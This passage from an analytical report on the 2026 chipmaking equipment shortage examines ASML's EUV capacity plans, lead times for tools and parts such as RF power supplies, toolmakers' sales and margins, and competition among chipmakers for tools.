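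Cutting the time per machine from 22 weeks to 15.5 would not quite cover the increase planned over two years. At 22 weeks each, the 65 low-NA machines of 2026 take up about 28 cabins at any one time. The 110 machines that ASML is considering for 2028 would take up about 33, even at 15.5 weeks. This estimate is rough, since it assumes that a machine spends the whole time in one cabin, but ASML seems to need only a handful of additional cabins. According to Dassen, prototypes and research machines occupied some cabins in July, and ASML was looking for somewhere else to put them, which would free up those cabins.

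This fits Fouquet's answer on the same call when he was asked whether the 2028 increase would require a new cleanroom. He said that all the planned and possible increases were based on ASML's existing space.

But faster assembly at ASML would do little to increase output unless Zeiss, Trumpf and the other suppliers keep up. Building 42 percent more machines requires 42 percent more mirrors and lasers.

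ASML is also building a second large campus in Eindhoven, but it will open too late to ease the shortage the company has announced. Work on the 350,000-square-metre campus began on 8 September, according to Xinhua's *ASML starts building new manufacturing campus to meet growing demand* (2026). The first phase should be complete in 2029 and hold at least 3,000 employees, most of whom will move from existing ASML sites. That could free space for assembly at those sites, but not before 2029.

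According to the same report, ASML announced plans in January to cut about 1,700 jobs, mostly in the Netherlands, even though it cannot build enough machines. The cuts probably do not affect assembly. In July Dassen reported costs for what he called a technology and IT transformation, mostly in research and development.

### How ASML's position changed during 2026

In January, ASML had some flexibility to build more machines, and its 2026 sales seemed to depend mainly on how quickly chipmakers could finish their new fabs, according to StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, a Chinese summary of that month's investor call. Some orders had already slipped to 2027. The supply of immersion scanners, however, was already tight.

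By April, ASML (2026) was planning for at least 60 low-NA EUV machines in 2026 and at least 80 in 2027. It warned of a shortage of chips rather than lithography machines. Memory makers had sold out for the year, and makers of logic chips, such as processors, expected supply limits beyond 2026. Dassen expected ASML to reach 80 machines in 2027 only if customers wanted that many.

In July ASML raised its figure for 2026 to about 65 machines and planned 30 percent more for 2027, or about 85. Orders for 2027 already came close to filling that capacity. When an analyst from the bank TD Cowen asked whether ASML was meeting demand, Fouquet answered that the capacity was there but that demand was "still fluctuating". Dassen said the figure of 85 balanced customers' requests against what ASML was asking of itself and its suppliers. He added that ASML would see what else it could do if customers needed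 considerably more.

Three months later, supply and demand were no longer in balance. In an interview reproduced in ASML's *Q3 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Fouquet said that even two successive 30 percent increases would leave customers short. His customers expected to be unable to meet demand for chips until at least 2028, and they were speeding up their plans and announcing new fabs. Many orders were now coming in for 2028, and some customers were also interested in ordering for 2029 and even 2030.

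| 2026 report | Low-NA EUV in 2026 | Plan for 2027 | Plan for 2028 | Supply against demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | At least 60 | At least 80 | Not given | 80 if demand supports it |
| July | About 65 | About 85 | About 110, under study | Capacity can meet demand |
| October | About 65 | About 85 | More than 110, under study | Planned supply too small in both years |

Between April and July, ASML raised its plan for 2027 from at least 80 machines to about 85, an increase of about 6 percent. Over roughly the same months, TSMC's tool forecast grew by 27 percent. These figures give an idea of how much faster a customer can revise a forecast than ASML can revise a production plan. They do not measure the shortfall, because they cover different years and TSMC's figure includes every kind of tool.

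The shortfall comes in 2027 and 2028 rather than 2026 partly because chipmakers don't need more scanners until they have cleanroom space for them. On the July call, an analyst from the bank Berenberg argued that a lack of this space was holding chipmakers back in 2026, and that more would become available in the next two years. As the new cleanrooms open, the delayed demand for scanners reaches ASML.

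Chipmakers also need more lithography for each wafer. Newer processes for both memory and processors use more EUV layers, and where EUV replaces extra rounds of DUV printing and etching, spending moves from etchers to scanners. In the second quarter, memory makers bought almost half of ASML's new systems by value, so TSMC has to compete with them for ASML's assembly capacity.

The announced shortage warrants some caution. ASML does not publish its order intake and has not quantified the gap between supply and demand. *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* (Nordqvist, 2026) points out that interest in a future order is not a completed sale, and that customers can still change their forecasts before ASML delivers. Chipmakers may also be asking for more scanners than they need, as TSMC's customers may be doing with chips. But by July, before the latest increase in demand,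 actual orders for 2027 had nearly filled a capacity of 85 machines.

### How many more machines does ASML plan to build?

In July ASML (2026) said that in 2027 it would add 30 percent to its 2026 capacity for low-NA EUV and immersion DUV scanners, the two kinds that advanced fabs use most. It was also investigating another 30 percent increase for 2028. Because the second increase would build on the first, the total would be 69 percent (1.3 × 1.3 = 1.69) rather than 60, a difference of about six low-NA EUV machines a year.

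| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028, if ASML adds another 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative to 2026 | 1.00 | 1.30 | 1.69 |
| Low-NA EUV machines | About 65 | About 85 | About 110 |
| Immersion DUV machines | About 130 | About 170 | About 220 |

ASML has committed only to the 2027 figures. In October, Fouquet still described the second 30 percent increase, for 2028, as an aspiration. Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) quotes him as saying that ASML was also looking at capacity beyond that, "especially in 2028 and beyond", which suggests he saw little chance of adding much more in 2027.

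ASML raises its production rate a little every quarter, so it ends each year building machines faster than it began. To make 65 machines in one year and 85 in the next at a steadily rising pace, it would have to reach a rate of about 75 a year around New Year. Extra mirror sets that Zeiss starts in late 2026 could arrive too late to add much to the 2027 total.

Wafer capacity will also grow faster than the number of machines, because the newer machines are faster. Dassen estimated that shipping 30 percent more EUV machines in 2027 than in 2026 would add about 45 percent more wafer capacity than the 2026 machines did, which means the average machine would be about 12 percent faster. Almost none of the 2027 machines will be the slower 3600D, and most will be the current model, the NXE:3800E, which can expose 230 wafers an hour.

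The next model, the NXE:3800F, should reach 260 wafers an hour. ASML will ship a few in 2027 and plans full volume for 2028. If ASML built 110 low-NA machines in 2028 and all of them were this model, it would add about 2.1 times as much capacity that year as it is adding in 2026. That is the optimistic case, and Fouquet still expects the current plan to leave customers short.

### Which machines are short?

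The shortage is clearest for low-NA EUV machines. ASML had nearly sold out of them for 2027 by July, and when Fouquet spoke in October of seeing further into future demand, he singled out EUV. Immersion DUV machines are probably short too, since the 30 percent increases that he called insufficient apply to both types. At the start of 2026, they were in shorter supply than EUV machines, after the previous year's mistaken forecast. Nikon also makes immersion scanners, but ASML sells most of them, and a fab cannot easily switch makers in a process it has already tuned.

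ASML's quarterly sales figures can be misleading here because they combine all types of lithography machine. ASML (2026) gives the totals for the end of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, and the July and October reports give the totals for later quarters.

| Quarter | New lithography machines sold, all types | Of these, High-NA EUV |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 94 | Not given |
| Q1 2026 | 67 | 2 |
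| Q2 2026 | 86 | 1 |
| Q3 2026 | 113 | Not given |

If ASML spreads the roughly 65 low-NA EUV scanners it plans to ship in 2026 evenly over the year, they would account for only about 16 of the third quarter's 113 machines. The rest are mostly DUV. ASML should ship about 195 low-NA EUV and immersion machines combined in 2026, but it had already sold 266 machines of all types by the end of September. At least 70 of those must therefore have been other types, mainly dry DUV scanners, which print coarser layers without the film of water used in immersion scanners.

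Sources imply different EUV shipment totals for 2025. StatementDog puts the total at 48, which would make 65 an increase of 35 percent, but Fouquet called it an increase of more than 50 percent. Most likely, StatementDog's figure includes High-NA machines and Fouquet's comparison leaves them out, although a few High-NA machines may not be enough to explain the whole difference.

High-NA machines are not in short supply in the same way, because chipmakers are only starting to use them. Intel uses them to print some layers of one processor family. Samsung intends to use them in volume production from 2028, and TSMC from around 2030. ASML says it is not giving up any High-NA output to make more low-NA machines.

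In the long run, High-NA could reduce demand for low-NA scanners. Customers have shown uses in which one High-NA exposure replaces three or four low-NA ones, and on some critical layers it can cut the number of process steps from about 100 to 10. However, a High-NA scanner covers only half as much area per exposure. ASML wants to solve this with larger masks, which could raise productivity by 40 percent, but it is targeting 2033 for them, according to TechSpot's *ASML targets 2033 for High-NA EUV with larger masks* (2026). TSMC is waiting until about 2030 to use High-NA, so the technology will do little to ease its tool shortage in 2027 or 2028.

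### Can upgrades make up for missing machines?

ASML also sells upgrades that make installed scanners faster, and in 2026 these have been the quickest way for a chipmaker to get more lithography capacity. They need no extra cleanroom space because the machine is already in place. In July ASML (2026) said that many upgrades are mostly software and take up little machine time. Fouquet said ASML had upgrades for every version of its low-NA and immersion scanners, and that customers were asking for new ones sooner.

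The gain from a single upgrade can be small. In April ASML announced one that raises the 3800E's output from 220 to 230 wafers an hour, or 4.5 percent. A fab would have to upgrade 23 machines to gain as much capacity as one new 3800E provides. Older machines may have more room for improvement, and a customer can install several upgrades over the years, but this one would add far less capacity than the 20 or so extra machines ASML plans to make in 2027.

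A larger speed increase depends on the light source. ASML has demonstrated a 1,000-watt source, which it expects will let low-NA scanners process at least 330 wafers an hour by 2031, 43 percent more than the 3800E does now. Immersion scanners should reach 330 wafers an hour much sooner, with the main models that ASML ships in 2027.

These speeds are for single exposures, and an advanced wafer needs dozens, so a scanner that exposes 230 wafers an hour yields far fewer finished wafers. Nordqvist notes that the fab's other tools also have to keep pace.

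Upgrades may still matter more for AI chips than their small gains in output suggest. Fouquet said that new scanners were going mainly to 2-nanometre production and would later go to the 1.4-nanometre generation, while many of the upgrades would serve earlier nodes. Those nodes include N3, on which most of the leading AI processors depend in 2026. Upgrades can raise the output of every installed scanner on TSMC's N3 lines by a few percent well before a machine ordered today would arrive.

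## Which other tools and parts are in short supply?

Chipmakers also face long waits for deposition tools, etchers and the machines that package and test chips. Lead times for many of these tools roughly doubled in 2026, partly because toolmakers cannot get enough parts. In the worst reported case, a component from Japan takes up to 40 months to arrive. There is much less evidence on inspection and cleaning tools.

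On 31 August the head of Applied Materials' Korean business, Park Gwang-sun, said its ability to meet demand for equipment was "limited in the short term", according to The Korea Times' *Applied Materials strives to cooperate with chipmakers to shorten equipment lead time* (2026). Most of the lead-time figures come from the Korean newspaper ETNews, which relies largely on unnamed companies, or from the Chinese trade site ijiwei.

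### Where the figures come from

TrendForce's *Chip Equipment Crunch Reportedly Pushes Lead Times to 24 Months* (19 August 2026) combines figures from both outlets. Lead times for some tools from one Korean supplier to TSMC and the American memory maker Micron rose from 3–4 months to 6–8. Imported radio-frequency power supplies, which etchers and many deposition tools need, could take up to 24 months.

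The Korean company's figure comes from an ETNews report published on 24 July, according to 金融界's *消息称五大半导体制造设备供应商主要产品交付周期已延长50~100%* (2026). Deep News' *Lead Times for Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Double as Orders Surge* gives a fuller English version. The company sells machines for both wafer processing and chip packaging, so the delay can't be tied to either type of tool from its figure alone.

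The July report also covered the five largest toolmakers, which together hold about 70 percent of the market. Lead times for their main products had grown to 1.5–2 times the usual length. A machine that normally took six months could now take more than a year.

TrendForce took the 24-month figure for imported power supplies from ijiwei, a Chinese site, and no Korean report supports it. "Imported" therefore probably means imported into China. Export controls could account for part of the wait, and a toolmaker in Japan or the United States might get the same power supply sooner. TrendForce also credits ijiwei for its lead times for deposition, etching, packaging and testing tools. Ijiwei was arguing that long waits abroad gave China's own toolmakers an opportunity, so its longest figures call for some caution.

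*TSMC says AI demand is straining the entire supply chain* (Chen, 2026) reports that in early June C.C. Wei had already listed equipment among the industry's bottlenecks, along with power, chip capacity and upstream suppliers. A month later, TSMC's finance chief told investors that he foresaw no bottlenecks to the company's own expansion. Both statements could be true if TSMC, as one of the largest buyers, had secured its tools ahead of smaller rivals.

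### Does a doubled lead time mean half as many tools?

A lead time is roughly the number of machines on order divided by the number the maker finishes each month. If a toolmaker finishes 100 machines a month and has 600 on order, a new customer waits six months. If customers then order another 600 at once, the wait doubles to a year, but the factory still ships 100 machines a month.

Toolmakers are shipping more than before. Choi's *New Fabs Line Up One After Another* (2026) reports that South Korea's imports of chipmaking equipment rose by 39.5 percent in the first half of 2026. Applied expects its chip-tool business to grow by more than 40 percent in the calendar year, according to Morningstar's *Applied Materials Sales, Profit Climb on Semiconductor Demand* (2026). Both figures probably measure the value of the equipment rather than the number of machines, so higher prices may explain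 some of the growth. Even so, long lead times in 2026 seem to come from orders growing faster than output rather than from a fall in output.

Worried customers also make the queue longer by ordering early. Samsung and SK hynix, the two large Korean memory makers, planned to order earlier than usual because of the delays, according to Deep News. *반도체 장비, 3년뒤 계약까지 줄섰다*, an ETNews article by Kwon (2026), reports that by November the five largest toolmakers were close to finalising contracts for 2028 and some had begun discussing orders for 2029. Such talks normally start 6 to 12 months before a tool goes into the fab. An order placed in 2026 for a machine wanted in 2029 adds to the backlog even though nobody is waiting for that machine yet, but it also puts the buyer ahead of chipmakers that order at the usual time.

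Kwon also reports that lead times had more than doubled and that some items took two years or more, compared with the normal three to six months, so the wait had probably grown since July. Kwon does not identify the slowest items, but they may include lithography machines because ASML is one of the five companies.

A later ETNews article puts the longest waits for chip tools at three years or more and refers to the early November story. That story describes contracts for delivery in about three years, which is different from a three-year wait after ordering, so two years or more is the safer figure.

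### Deposition and etching tools

Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron lead both markets. They also compete in deposition with more specialised companies, such as ASM International of the Netherlands, whose machines build films one layer of atoms at a time.

Lead times for conventional deposition tools and etchers have doubled to 12 months, according to TrendForce, which agrees with the ETNews figures for the largest makers. The two reports may not be independent, since ijiwei may have relied on the ETNews report, which came out almost four weeks before TrendForce's article. But Park Gwang-sun's statement also supports the figures, though he did not single out a type of tool. As an executive at the leading maker of deposition tools, he had little reason to exaggerate how badly his company was serving its customers.

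Chip designs help explain the demand for deposition and etching tools. Flash memory makers deposit a stack of hundreds of films and then etch narrow holes through all of them, so taller stacks need more of both tools. TSMC's N2 transistors also need extra deposition and etching because the gate, the electrode that switches the current on and off, wraps around several thin sheets of silicon. The fab makes these sheets by depositing alternating films of two materials and etching one away. TSMC is therefore competing with the memory makers for these tools, as it is for scanners.

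Chinese toolmakers deliver only slightly faster. AMEC takes about nine months to deliver etchers, and Piotech takes about ten to deliver deposition tools. This suggests that they have trouble getting parts too, although they may simply have many orders. Their shorter waits mostly help Chinese chipmakers, which already buy from them.

### Inspection, measurement and cleaning tools

KLA dominates inspection and measurement. Hitachi High-Tech of Japan makes electron microscopes that measure the width of printed lines, and Lasertec, also Japanese, makes machines that inspect EUV reticles.

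A shortage of inspection and measurement tools is plausible, but the evidence is weak. ETNews reported that lead times at five companies, including KLA, were 1.5 to 2 times the usual length. That range covers the whole group, so KLA's own lead times could be at either end. TrendForce gives no separate figure for inspection or measurement tools.

Inspection tools depend on some parts that are hard to make, including precision lenses. During the previous equipment shortage, KLA and other companies warned customers of waits of up to 18 months for some key machines, and lenses were among the scarce parts (SemiMedia, 2022, summarising Nikkei Asia). Shortages of such parts could matter again in 2026.

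Cleaning tools come mainly from two Japanese companies, Tokyo Electron and Screen Holdings. Tokyo Electron is one of the five companies in the ETNews report, but neither that report nor TrendForce singles out cleaning tools. The makers are presumably busy, because every new production line needs many of these machines, but that doesn't necessarily mean the tools are in short supply.

A late cleaning tool would probably do more immediate harm than a late inspection tool, because fabs must remove residue from a wafer before adding the next layer. At many steps, fabs inspect only a sample of their wafers, so if they are short of inspection tools they can sometimes check fewer wafers, at the risk of finding a fault later.

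### Packaging and testing machines

Several kinds of machine turn finished wafers into AI processors. Disco of Japan makes the grinders that thin the wafers and the saws that cut them into chips. Besi of the Netherlands, ASMPT of Singapore and Hanmi of South Korea make bonders, which attach chips to one another or to a base. Advantest of Japan and Teradyne of the United States make most of the machines that test the chips electrically.

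High-end packaging and testing equipment takes more than 18 months to arrive, according to TrendForce, compared with 12 to 24 months for wafer-processing and memory tools. ETNews found a smaller increase at one Korean company that sells such equipment to Micron. The company's lead times had grown by half, though some of its machines took more than a year. The difference may be due to the type of machine, since the 18-month figure covers only high-end equipment. A shortage is therefore likely, but its extent beyond the most advanced models is unclear.

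Forecast demand has also risen a little faster for packaging and testing equipment than for wafer fab equipment. At the end of August, SEMI, the industry association that organises Semicon Taiwan, raised its forecasts of 2028 sales by 16 percent for packaging equipment, 13 percent for testing equipment and 10 percent for wafer fab equipment, based on its figures in the Taipei Times. The higher forecasts suggest that manufacturers will have more machines to build, but they do not prove that deliveries are late.

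The machines that make substrates have even longer lead times. Kwon reported on 25 November that some machines for making the most advanced type, called FC-BGA, now take about 30 months to arrive after being ordered, up from about 6. Some large substrate makers are paying in advance to get machines sooner, but only a few companies have a supplier's commitment to deliver. This supports the Unimicron chairman's warning in September about Japanese suppliers.

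A large AI processor needs a substrate no matter who makes the chip, though this shortage does not explain why TSMC's own tools might be late.

### How one late part delays a whole machine

An etcher cannot process wafers if it is missing its vacuum chamber, pumps, valves, gas controls, power supplies or wafer holder. The toolmaker can sometimes ship the rest of the machine and add the missing part later at the customer's fab.

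Suppose a company builds a deposition tool from parts that all take 4 months to arrive, and needs 2 months to assemble and test it. The customer gets the tool after 6 months. If the lead time for one part rises to 10 months, the customer waits 12. The other parts will sit in storage for 6 months, or the half-built machine will take up factory space that the company could have used for another tool.

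One Korean maker of deposition tools told ETNews in September about the increase from 4 to 10 months. The 2 months for assembly is an assumption, so the match with the 12-month lead time in TrendForce's article may be a coincidence. Still, a late part can double a tool's lead time even when the toolmaker has plenty of workers and factory space.

Small risks of delay also add up when a machine has many parts. If a tool needs 50 critical parts and each has a 98 percent chance of arriving on time, independently of the others, the chance that all 50 arrive on time is about 36 percent.

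Toolmakers can protect themselves by keeping parts in stock or ordering them before a customer orders the tool. They probably do this to some extent, since they can deliver an etcher in 12 months when its power supply takes 24, although it's possible that only a few models of power supply take that long. But ordering early means relying on a forecast. A toolmaker that had to wait two years for a part would have ordered its 2026 supply in 2024, long before TSMC's tool forecast nearly doubled.

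### Which parts are scarce?

The longest reported wait is for a part used in machines that process chips with lasers. A Korean maker of these machines said it had to wait up to 40 months for a key Japanese component, according to Kwon (2026), in *반도체 장비 부품 납기 2배로…최대 40개월도 걸려*. The company offered to pay extra, but the supplier said it lacked the capacity to deliver faster. The company said it would struggle to build its machines at all without another source.

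This is an extreme case involving one unnamed company and one unnamed part. *Chip equipment makers face waits of up to 40 months* (Wang, 2026) gave the same maximum two days later, but it probably drew on the same report, so it adds little independent support. A Korean packaging-tool maker that buys its parts within South Korea described a much milder delay, with parts that used to take 4 months now taking at least 6.

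**Power supplies.** Etchers and many deposition tools use a plasma to react with the wafer or to form a film on it. A radio-frequency power supply sustains the plasma with a current that, in many tools, oscillates 13.56 million times a second. Two American companies, Advanced Energy and MKS, are major makers. A toolmaker cannot easily switch to another model, because a small difference in how it delivers power can change the plasma and therefore the shape of what the tool etches. After a switch, the chipmaker would have to test its process again. The reported 24 months makes this the best-documented shortage of a specific type of part, although the figure comes from a single Chinese source.

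Most etching and deposition takes place at very low pressure, so the tools need **vacuum pumps** to remove air and used gases, and **valves** to control the flow and seal the chamber. Edwards of Britain and Ebara of Japan are leading makers of the pumps, and VAT of Switzerland is the leading maker of the valves. Both parts were on Nikkei Asia's list of shortages in 2022, along with microcontrollers and engineering plastics. TrendForce gives no 2026 lead time for either, so a new shortage is possible but not documented there.

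**Ceramics.** Many tools hold the wafer on an electrostatic chuck, a ceramic plate with electrodes inside that grip the wafer electrically. The plate has to survive the plasma and keep the wafer at an even temperature. Japanese companies such as NGK and Kyocera make many of the industry's ceramic parts. Chucks also wear out, so toolmakers have to compete for them with fabs that need replacements. The reported lead times don't cover ceramics or pumps, and the general delays in parts from Japan are only indirect evidence of a ceramics shortage.

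Toolmakers send their own engineers to install and adjust machines at a customer's fab. Park Gwang-sun said Applied was working to provide technical and workforce support as its Korean customers expanded abroad, including SK hynix in Indiana and Samsung in Texas. Building in more places at once requires more of these engineers, but Park did not say they were in short supply.

Parts makers have been slow to expand because they do not know how long the boom will last. Wallstreetcn, in its account of the September ETNews report, describes Japanese suppliers as particularly cautious about investing. Their caution is reasonable, since a parts maker has to pay for a new factory now and would waste the money if chipmakers cut their orders before it opened. An industry source told ETNews that even suppliers who started expanding immediately would be too late to meet current demand.

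The shortage of 2021 and 2022 may not be a good guide to how long this one will last. Waits reached 18 months then too, and chipmakers such as Samsung and TSMC sent senior executives abroad during the pandemic to secure equipment, according to Asiae's *Without Equipment, Semiconductor Development Also 'Fail'*. But the pandemic had disrupted the supply of parts, and some of that supply could return once factories and shipping recovered. In 2026 the main cause is a wave of new fabs, so suppliers have to build new capacity.

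### What the toolmakers say about expanding

Park Gwang-sun expected Applied to be "much better positioned" to meet demand in two to three years, or between the summer of 2028 and the summer of 2029. He said the company was planning with its customers for at least the next three years instead of three or six months. Ordering the slowest parts and building the tools would take roughly that long, although he did not say that parts were the limit.

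Applied's chief executive, Gary Dickerson, came closer to doing so on 12 November. He told analysts that the AI industry could grow only as fast as the chip industry expanded, and that Applied was working more closely with customers and suppliers to coordinate capacity, according to 金融界's *应用材料2026财年第四财季营收104.1亿美元、同比增53%，净利润27.2亿美元* (2026). His mention of suppliers suggests that Applied's own factories are only part of the constraint. Applied also described demand for chips as "much higher than supply", as Ehsan (2026) reports in *Applied Materials Says Chip Demand Remains "Much Higher Than Supply"*, but this doesn't show how large the shortage of tools is.

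Applied is also expanding its EPIC programme, in which it develops new processes with chipmakers and universities. The expansion may bring new tools into production sooner, but it does not add capacity for building existing ones.

ETNews, citing industry sources rather than the companies, reports that Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and KLA all have longer lead times and are close to completing their 2028 contracts. One senior industry figure said that toolmakers that had secured extra capacity in advance were running at full capacity and that the others were constantly late with deliveries, but he did not say which companies were in which group. The 2028 contracts show that the three companies expect to deliver tools that year, but not how much each is expanding or whether factory space, parts or workers will limit its output.

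### Reported lead times in 2026

| Tool or part | Lead time | Source | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main tools of the five largest makers | 1.5 to 2 times the usual | Deep News | July |
| Slowest tools, type not given | 2 years or more | Kwon | November |
| Deposition and etching, conventional | 12 months, double the usual | TrendForce | August |
| Inspection and measurement | No separate figure; KLA is one of the five largest makers | Deep News | July |
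| Cleaning | No separate figure; Tokyo Electron is one of the five largest makers | Deep News | July |
| Packaging and testing, high-end | More than 18 months | TrendForce | August |
| Some tools from a Korean supplier to TSMC | 6–8 months, up from 3–4 | TrendForce | August |
| Some machines for making substrates | About 30 months, up from about 6 | Kwon | November |
| Imported radio-frequency power supplies | Up to 24 months | TrendForce | August |
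| Parts for deposition tools | Up to 10 months, from 4 | Kwon | September |
| Japanese part for laser tools | Up to 40 months | Kwon | September |
| Korean parts for packaging tools | At least 6 months, up from 4 | Kwon | September |

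## What does the shortage mean for equipment suppliers?

The shortage has brought the large toolmakers record sales and higher profits in 2026. They must also decide how far to expand, which is risky because customers may cancel some of their orders once tools become easier to get.

### Sales, margins and guidance

ASML, Applied Materials and Lam Research all sold at least 50 percent more in their latest quarter than a year earlier.

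| Company and quarter | Sales | A year earlier | Growth | Forecast for the next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML, July–September | €11.7 billion | €7.5 billion | 56% | €14.2–15.2 billion |
| Applied Materials, August–October | $10.41 billion | $6.80 billion | 53% | $10.6–11.6 billion |
| Lam Research, July–September | $8.22 billion | $5.32 billion | 55% | About $8.60 billion |

Evertiq gives ASML's 2026 figures, 金融界 gives Applied's, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Lam Research beat estimates but shares sold off after Q1 2027 filing* (2026) gives Lam's. The comparisons come from the companies' own results, including Applied Materials (2025) and Lam Research (2025). Applied started from a weak base because its sales had fallen 3 percent the year before. Over two years, its sales grew about 48 percent.

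ASML expects the fastest growth. The midpoint of its fourth-quarter sales forecast is 26 percent above the third quarter, and it expects sales of 44–45 billion euros for the whole year, up from 32.7 billion in 2025. The midpoint of Applied's forecast is about 7 percent above its latest quarter, but Ehsan mentions a 14-week quarter, a week longer than usual. If Applied was forecasting that quarter, its sales per week would barely change, as one would expect if something other than demand is limiting its deliveries.

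Tokyo Electron expects its annual operating profit to rise 87 percent to 1.17 trillion yen (7.4 billion dollars), according to Reuters' *Tokyo Electron sees robust profit growth amid jitters over AI returns* (2026). Its finance chief, Hiroshi Kawamoto, said there were no signs of customers' interest slowing. KLA sells inspection tools to the same fabs, so their spending should increase its sales too. In October, Advantest, which makes chip testers, raised its full-year sales forecast by 9 percent to 1.863 trillion yen, its second increase since July, according to 日本時事新聞's *アドバンテスト、通期予想を再び上方修正 売上高1兆8630億円に 中間期は過去最高* (2026).

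ASML's gross margin, the share of sales left after the direct cost of making its products, rose to 57.5 percent, from 54.0 percent in the second quarter and 51.6 percent a year earlier. Applied's adjusted margin rose from 48.1 to 50.6 percent. Ehsan argues that a shortage lets toolmakers charge more, and higher prices probably explain part of these gains. But newer models also tend to earn more per machine, and ASML sold more upgrades than it had expected.

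Most of the improvement in Applied's profit seems to come from volume. The operating margin of its chip-tool business, which unlike gross margin counts costs such as research, rose from 29.3 to 38.8 percent, almost four times the rise in the company's gross margin. Applied can sell 64 percent more tools without spending 64 percent more on research, so each extra sale adds a lot to profit. For the same reason, profit drops sharply when sales fall.

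### How large could the market become?

SEMI expects sales of wafer fab equipment to rise from 117 billion dollars in 2025 to 220 billion in 2028, according to the Taipei Times. That is growth of about 23 percent a year. SEMI published the forecast on 1 September, raising its 2028 figure from 200 billion.

Applied has since become more optimistic about 2027. On 12 November its chief executive, Gary Dickerson, said he expected industry spending on these tools to rise by more than 30 percent that year. If the market grew by 30 percent in both 2026 and 2027, it would reach 198 billion dollars in 2027, and SEMI's forecast would imply only 11 percent growth in 2028. ASML is looking for ways to add more than 30 percent to its capacity in 2028, so SEMI's figure may already be too low.

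Forecasts for packaging have also changed quickly. In July SEMI (2026) reported that sales of packaging and assembly equipment reached a record 6 billion dollars in 2025, and predicted that they would grow by 9.2 percent in 2026. Applied, one of the largest sellers of these tools, now expects its own advanced packaging business to grow by about 90 percent in 2026. SEMI's forecast looks low, although Applied may be gaining market share and its tools serve the most advanced part of the market.

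None of these forecasts is independent of the boom. SEMI represents equipment suppliers, and Dickerson runs one. Their forecasts also rely heavily on what chipmakers tell them, so if chipmakers overestimate their needs, the forecasts will be too high.

### How suppliers decide who gets a tool

Toolmakers ration tools mainly through their production schedules. Each order gets a slot in the assembly plan with an expected delivery date. A chipmaker that orders late gets a later slot, which is why Samsung and SK hynix looked into ordering earlier than usual.

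Toolmakers can also move slots between customers. If one chipmaker's building is behind schedule, it makes sense to send the machine to another that has a finished cleanroom. Applied is tracking more than 20 new fabs and line expansions due to ramp up in 2027. Its finance chief, Brice Hill, told analysts that a lack of cleanrooms still limits how much equipment the industry can take in. A chipmaker that builds its cleanroom early therefore has a better chance of getting a tool when a slot opens. This may be one reason TSMC is building nearly 20 plants at once.

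Customers also share forecasts to help suppliers plan. Applied's largest customers now give it forecasts up to eight quarters ahead, which helps it order parts with long lead times. But the customer usually owes nothing if the forecast is wrong.

A deposit is a stronger commitment because the customer loses money if it cancels. It also gives the supplier cash to buy parts. ASML has long asked customers to pay part of a scanner's price before delivery, and some substrate makers are now paying in advance for their machines too. Long-term agreements go further by fixing quantities or delivery dates over several years. In November, the five largest toolmakers were close to finalising contracts for 2028 that seem to be of this kind, although the penalties for cancelling are not public.

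In a few cases, customers have helped pay for a supplier's research. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung agreed to buy a combined 23 percent of ASML and to put 1.38 billion euros into its research, mainly to speed up the development of EUV. That gave ASML money it could keep even if orders fell.

Toolmakers have good reasons not to raise prices until the queue disappears. They sell to a small number of chipmakers over decades, and a chipmaker that felt exploited could choose a rival's tools for its next node. ASML has no rival in EUV, but a very high price would encourage its customers to use more DUV steps instead.

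### Who competes with TSMC for tools?

TSMC is one of the largest buyers, but most tools go to other companies. If tools make up 70 percent of its 2026 capex, TSMC will spend about 43 billion dollars on them. If the wafer fab equipment market grows at SEMI's average rate, it will reach about 144 billion dollars, and TSMC's share would be around 30 percent. The true share is probably a little lower, because some of the 43 billion pays for packaging and testing machines.

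| Buyer | Main products | Signs of demand for tools in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | Memory, contract chipmaking | Orders earlier than usual; a new HBM plant ahead of schedule |
| SK hynix | Memory | Orders earlier than usual; several fab projects |
| Micron | Memory | Longer waits from a Korean supplier it shares with TSMC |
| Intel | Processors, contract chipmaking | High-NA EUV already in use |
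| SMIC | Contract chipmaking in China | More than $8 billion of spending on equipment |
| CXMT | Memory in China | 50,000–60,000 more wafers a month |
| YMTC | Flash memory in China | A third phase of its fab under construction |

The memory makers are probably TSMC's strongest competitors for tools, and high memory prices have given them plenty of money. SK hynix said in October that it would return about 75 billion dollars to shareholders, which is more than TSMC's capital budget for 2026. Samsung expects to start production at a new HBM plant a year early, according to a headline on 金融界, so it will need its tools sooner.

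Some tools sold to memory makers help TSMC, because AI processors need high-bandwidth memory and extra TSMC wafers would be of little use without it. But memory makers also buy tools for flash and ordinary memory, and suppliers have no simple way to prioritize AI chips.

Chinese demand is also large. TrendForce reports that CXMT's expansion alone implies 35–43 billion yuan (roughly $5–6 billion) of equipment.

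### Do export controls free any tools?

Export controls have so far freed few, if any, tools for TSMC. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to sell EUV scanners to China, so ASML has no Chinese EUV orders to redirect. Controls also cover advanced immersion scanners and many American tools for advanced chips, but Chinese fabs can still buy equipment for older processes.

China's share of Applied's sales fell from 35 to 28 percent in the year to July 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Applied Materials Q3 2026* (2026). The share fell because other customers bought more, not because tools shifted away from China. Applied's total sales rose by 24.8 percent to 9.12 billion dollars over the same period, so its Chinese sales were about 2.6 billion in both years.

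Hill expects China to make up less than 25 percent of Applied's business in 2027. Applied's sales to China could still grow in dollars if its total sales rose by 30 percent. Lam's sales to China were 2.88 billion dollars in the September quarter, or 35 percent of its total sales.

Tighter controls on sales to China could free more of toolmakers' capacity. China accounted for 36.5 percent of global equipment sales in 2025, and Chinese toolmakers met about 23 percent of that demand, according to TrendForce. Foreign toolmakers' sales to China were therefore about 28 percent of the world market, which is the most that a complete ban could free. TSMC could not use many of these machines in its advanced fabs, so the suppliers would have to use the floor space, parts and engineers to build other models. They could not do this where the scarce part, such as an EUV mirror, is specific to an advanced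 machine.

### Why orders can overstate demand

A chipmaker that expects to receive less than it orders has a reason to order more than it needs. It can also order early, which brings demand forward from a later year. In both cases, the toolmaker sees more demand than there really is.

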